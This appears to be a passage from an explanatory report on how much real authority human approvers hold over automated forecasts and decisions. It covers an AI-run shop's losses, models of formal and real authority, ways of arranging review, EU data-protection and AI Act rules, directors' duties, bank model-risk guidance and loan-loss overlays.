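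People still do a good deal in these businesses, which Fortune (2026) describes as having no human decision-makers. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when needed. The workers also make up for Luna's mistakes. It scheduled nobody for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute, and one employee said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things.

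The shop had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for those months was $30,000, so if the figure includes rent, almost half of the loss came from a lease that Luna didn't choose. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report in September that the shop was still losing money. A human manager might also have lost money in a new shop, and Andon Labs didn't run a similar shop under a person to compare. Luna's forecasts also have no separate baseline, so nobody can calculate whether its judgement was better than a simple ordering rule.

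Some of the losses did come from Luna's decisions. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It also responded to 27 late arrivals with friendly reassurance. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By then Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. According to the company's account, as described in Pirate Wires, Luna made the decision only after a person prompted it.

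## What does final decision authority amount to in practice?

The buyer who approved the 18 cases of iced tea had the right to refuse them, but he may have clicked "approve" without looking at the order. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. They wrote about managers and subordinates, but the distinction also fits a person who approves what software proposes.

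### When approving without checking makes sense

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager can always overrule a subordinate, but she has to spend time to find out which option is best. If she hasn't, accepting his proposal is better than picking another option blindly, as long as their goals are similar enough. He then has real authority over the decision, although she keeps formal authority.

Let E be the chance that the manager has studied the decision, e the chance that the subordinate has, and B the value to the company of the best option. The subordinate has goals of his own, so the option he prefers is worth only a share α of B to the company on average. Before subtracting the cost of the manager's time, the average value of a decision is

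E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose the subordinate is an ordering system that always has a proposal, so e is 1. The best order is worth €100 and α is 0.9. A manager who studies one order in ten gets an average of 10 + 81 = €91 and leaves the system with real authority over the other nine. Studying half of them raises the average to €95, which pays only if the extra work costs less than €4 per order. If α is 0.5, the same extra checking raises the average from €55 to €75. For ordering software, α depends largely on how well the objective function matches the company's goals, so managers who choose the objective carefully have less need to check each order. (The model assumes that a manager who has studied an order always knows best, which the research on overrides contradicts.)

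Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that it encourages initiative. If a planner expects her director to replace her plan half the time, she loses half the reward for working out a good one. Software has no motivation to lose when people overrule it, so this argument applies only to the planner.

### How an approver loses influence

Selecting the options can affect a decision more than choosing among them. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the company executive Tony Bader, gives the example of a procurement director who receives a ranked list of suppliers. If the software shortlists the best supplier 70% of the time, even a director with perfect judgement can pick that supplier at most 70% of the time. Bader also warns that oversight becomes a formality when managers must defend every departure from a recommendation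 but can accept one with a click. He offers no data on how common this is.

The default setting determines what happens when the approver does nothing. Suppose 100 orders are waiting and a buyer reviews 60 of them before the supplier's deadline. If unreviewed orders go out automatically, the software has made the final decision on the other 40. If those orders wait for approval, the shops may run out of 40 products.

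An approver can also get involved too late. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate.

Workload was the main limit at the British retailer. Each of the four forecasters had an average of 22 seconds per forecast, but changed about 520 of her 6,500 forecasts a week. If each change took four minutes, the changes alone filled almost 35 hours of a 40-hour week, leaving about three seconds for each of the other 5,980 forecasts. The retailer would have needed about 22 full-time forecasters to give every forecast two minutes.

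People may not notice how little influence they have. Fildes and Goodwin describe an illusion of control, in which forecasters see adjustment as a skill and come to believe they control the demand they are predicting. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters to review the most important products first, before they tire.

A company can test an approver's influence by planting some wrong proposals among the real ones and making sure that any she approves are cancelled before they take effect. If she catches two out of 20, her approval is a weak safeguard. Counting her refusals wouldn't measure her influence, because a very good system would give her little to refuse.

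### Four ways to arrange approval

Suppose software proposes 1,000 orders a week, of which 50 are large. Four of the large orders contain mistakes that would cost €5,000 each, and 40 small orders contain mistakes that would cost €50 each, for a total of €22,000. A careful review of an order takes six minutes and catches 80% of mistakes, while a hurried one takes 72 seconds and catches 20%. If software flags 100 unusual orders, those include half of the mistakes in large orders and half of those in small orders.

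| Arrangement | Hours a week | Losses prevented that week |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every order carefully | 100 | €17,600 |
| Approve every order in a hurry | 20 | €4,400 |
| Approve only the large orders | 5 | €16,000 |
| Review only the flagged orders | 10 | €8,800 |
| Audit 50 random orders afterwards | 5 | None |

Careful approval of everything prevents the most losses, but it takes 95 hours more than approving only large orders and saves an extra €1,600. That is about €17 an hour, less than many companies pay a buyer. Approving everything carefully suits a business with few decisions and large stakes, such as a firm that builds two factories a year. Reviewers also make mistakes. The merchants' vetoes in the 2020 car-parts experiment lowered profit, so a company should count the good proposals that reviewers refuse as well as the bad ones they catch.

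A threshold works well when a few decisions carry most of the risk, but it misses small mistakes that share a cause. If someone enters the wrong case size and each of 10,000 small orders grows by €30, the company buys €300,000 of unneeded stock without any order coming near the threshold. People can also avoid review by splitting a large order in two.

Reviewing exceptions catches orders that look strange, such as one for 4,000 bottles instead of 400, but misses mistakes that look normal. At the bakery whose software treated sales as demand, stock never fell by more than 7% in one period, so a rule that flagged changes of more than 10% would have missed the whole decline.

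An audit can find such patterns because it covers many decisions together, but it comes too late to stop the orders it examines. If a fault affects 2% of orders, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. If only one order in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. An audit therefore suits decisions that the company repeats or can reverse. In this example, combining an audit with approval of large orders would take ten hours a week and cover most of what each misses alone.

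### Which decisions the law reserves for people

European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions about people, but it has no general rule that a person must approve a sales forecast.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company makes a decision about a person solely by automated means and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. A company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

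A decision still falls under Article 22 if a person only nominally approves it. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court found that the agency had real authority, although the lender had the formal right to decide. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of the rule but still treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

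Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns the design of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and credit scoring of individuals. A person overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when she is relying on it too readily, and disregard, override or stop it. Another article requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every output.

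These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Most demand and sales forecasts fall outside both articles because they concern products and not individuals. A forecast of 412 bottles of tea decides nothing about any particular customer, even if the retailer trained its model on loyalty-card data (other parts of the GDPR still govern that data). The same retailer can cross the line with a neighbouring system:

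| Use | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tea sales and ordering stock | No | No |
| Forecasting how many staff a shop needs on Saturday | No | No |
| Allocating tasks according to each worker's past behaviour | If fully automated and the effect is significant | Yes |
| Rejecting job applicants automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring a person's application for store credit | If the score largely determines the result | Yes |

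### What company law expects of directors

Directors may rely on forecasts that other people and their models produce, but they can't hand over their responsibility. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires them to use independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. Because a model is not a person, this protection presumably covers reliance on the finance director who presents the model's forecast. Courts have so far said little about boards that relied on a model, so older cases are the best guide.

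In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company after a meeting of about two hours that included a 20-minute oral presentation. Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent for not informing themselves, whether or not the price was good. In a 2011 Australian case, directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on management and the auditors, but the judge held that they should have read the accounts and noticed the mistake themselves.

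These cases suggest that a board approving a budget based on a sales model should know what the model is for and how accurate it has been, and should question any forecast that contradicts other things the directors know. The board doesn't need to check the model's code. But if the model predicts 20% growth while the company is closing a fifth of its shops, the directors can't defend themselves by saying the model was complicated.

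### Bank supervisors' rules on models

Banks have the most developed rules on who may change a model's output. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It centers on *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. An approver who lacks any of these has at most formal authority.

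The new American guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on such systems. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, so for now American supervisors offer banks less detailed advice than before.

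The British rules are more specific about overrides. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. When such a bank changes a model's output, the regulator expects it to:

- record why the change is needed, how the bank calculated it and when the bank will reduce or remove it;
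- get approval at a suitable level, such as a risk committee, if the model or portfolio is important;
- have someone independent review the change, in more depth for larger changes;
- show decision makers the results both with and without the change;
- check how well past changes performed, and treat one that keeps recurring as a sign that the model may need repair.

Few of the demand-planning departments in the earlier studies did as much. The recurring-change rule would be especially useful in such departments, because a better model could remove the need for planners to correct the same fault every month.

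The British principles apply to any technology, so they cover generative AI, which the American guidance does not. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) extended them to how these banks assess their stress-test models. But banks doubt that the current methods will last. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from regulated firms said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. That would shift banks from approving individual decisions towards reviewing exceptions and auditing results.

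### Managers' adjustments to forecasts of loan losses

IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, requires banks to set money aside for loan losses before they happen, so the amount is a forecast. If customers owe €1 billion, 2% of that is likely to default, and the bank expects to lose 40% of what defaults, the model's figure is €1 billion × 0.02 × 0.4 = €8 million. Managers who think the model misses something, such as the effect of a new tariff on exporters, can add to this figure. Banks call such a change an *overlay* or *post-model adjustment*. It overrides a baseline forecast, like the planner's change for the street festival.

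The argument for overlays is also the same. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) advises banks to build a new risk into the model only if they have enough data, and concludes that an overlay is the better way for most banks to account for emerging risks.

Overlays made up 9% of the allowances for loan losses at a sample of European banks in 2025, down from 10% in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026). If these adjustments by managers only added to the total, they raised the models' figures by about a tenth. But a net figure can be much smaller than the changes behind it. A bank that adds €30 million for one group of borrowers and subtracts €21 million for another reports a net overlay of €9 million, although it has changed its forecasts by €51 million.

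Forvis Mazars traces banks' use of overlays to 2020, when the pandemic created conditions absent from the models' historical data. The war in Ukraine, the energy crisis and economic uncertainty then gave banks reasons to keep using overlays they might have dropped after the pandemic. KPMG's *Navigating IFRS 9 PMAs* reports that their use has declined in Britain.

Supervisors worry that banks use overlays carelessly and leave risks out of them. *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays* describes warnings from the European Banking Authority and the Bank of England in late 2023 about how banks were using overlays. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025) reports that the British regulator pointed out that current risks differ from those the models were built to capture, and told banks to check that their adjustments were complete.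 The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has asked for clearer accounting guidance on overlays in comments published by the Bank for International Settlements.

Little public evidence shows whether overlays proved right. To check, outsiders would need each model's figure, the overlay and the eventual losses for the same loans. *Academic research on application of IFRS 7 from Lancaster University* found that banks disclose adjustments inconsistently, sometimes within one bank's reports. British banks are supposed to evaluate their past adjustments, so some may have this evidence internally.

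Even with full records, a single outcome would prove little. Suppose a recession has a 20% chance and would add €100 million to losses. The right overlay is €20 million, but it will turn out to be €20 million too high if there is no recession and €80 million too low if there is one. A retailer can average such errors over thousands of products and weeks, whereas a bank sees only a few recessions in a generation, and each one affects all its loans together. The pandemic is a particularly poor test because governments supported borrowers on a huge scale, so low losses don't show that a forecast made without assuming that support was unreasonable.

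Managers could also use an overlay to make profits look steadier, because adding one lowers this year's profit and releasing it raises a later year's. Requiring a bank to say in advance when it will remove an overlay makes this harder.

### Must a person decide so that someone is accountable?

One argument for human approval, however accurate the system, is that a person should have to answer for its decisions, such as refusing someone a loan or ordering £1 million of unsaleable stock. Nobody can fine a program, dismiss it or make it explain itself in court. People who know they will have to answer for a decision should also be careful about approving it.

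The opposing argument is that requiring a person's approval often shifts blame to that person without giving them more control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent, while the system's designers escape it.

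Experiments give the first argument some support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked people to carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants made fewer mistakes caused by relying on the aid when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability can make people try harder, but this helps only if they have some way to do better. The participants in the flight tasks had the time and the instruments to check the aid. In the Airbnb pricing experiment, paying people for accuracy increased their effort but did not significantly reduce their errors.

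People who approve forecasts in organisations often cannot check them properly. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Green also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let the institutions behind them avoid responsibility. He studied governments, but the retailer's forecasters faced the same difficulty. If 1% of a forecaster's 6,500 weekly forecasts went badly wrong, she would have let through 65 bad ones a week. Blaming her for them would not show whether she had been careful, because three seconds per forecast was too little time to find them.

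The legal record also gives reason to doubt how much accountability a signature creates. After the Trans Union case, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most of Centro's directors were found to have broken the law but were not fined. Their reputations still suffered, which may be enough to deter people whose careers depend on board seats.

British bank regulation separates accountability for decisions from approval of each one, although both arguments tend to rely on the same person doing both. A named senior manager is responsible for a bank's whole system for managing models, including how it tests them and who may change their output, but does not approve each result. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, takes a similar view of AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*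 (2026), a law firm's summary of the authority's October 2026 paper, reports that the authority wants meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise concerns or challenge decisions.

Another reason to involve a person in individual loan and job decisions is that an applicant may have facts the system did not collect, and a reviewer with the time and power to change the result can hear them. This reason does not apply to orders for iced tea. If the retailer throws away tea every week because its managers set a target of keeping it in stock 99 weeks in 100, those managers should answer for the waste. The buyer who approved the orders should answer only for mistakes he had a fair chance to catch.
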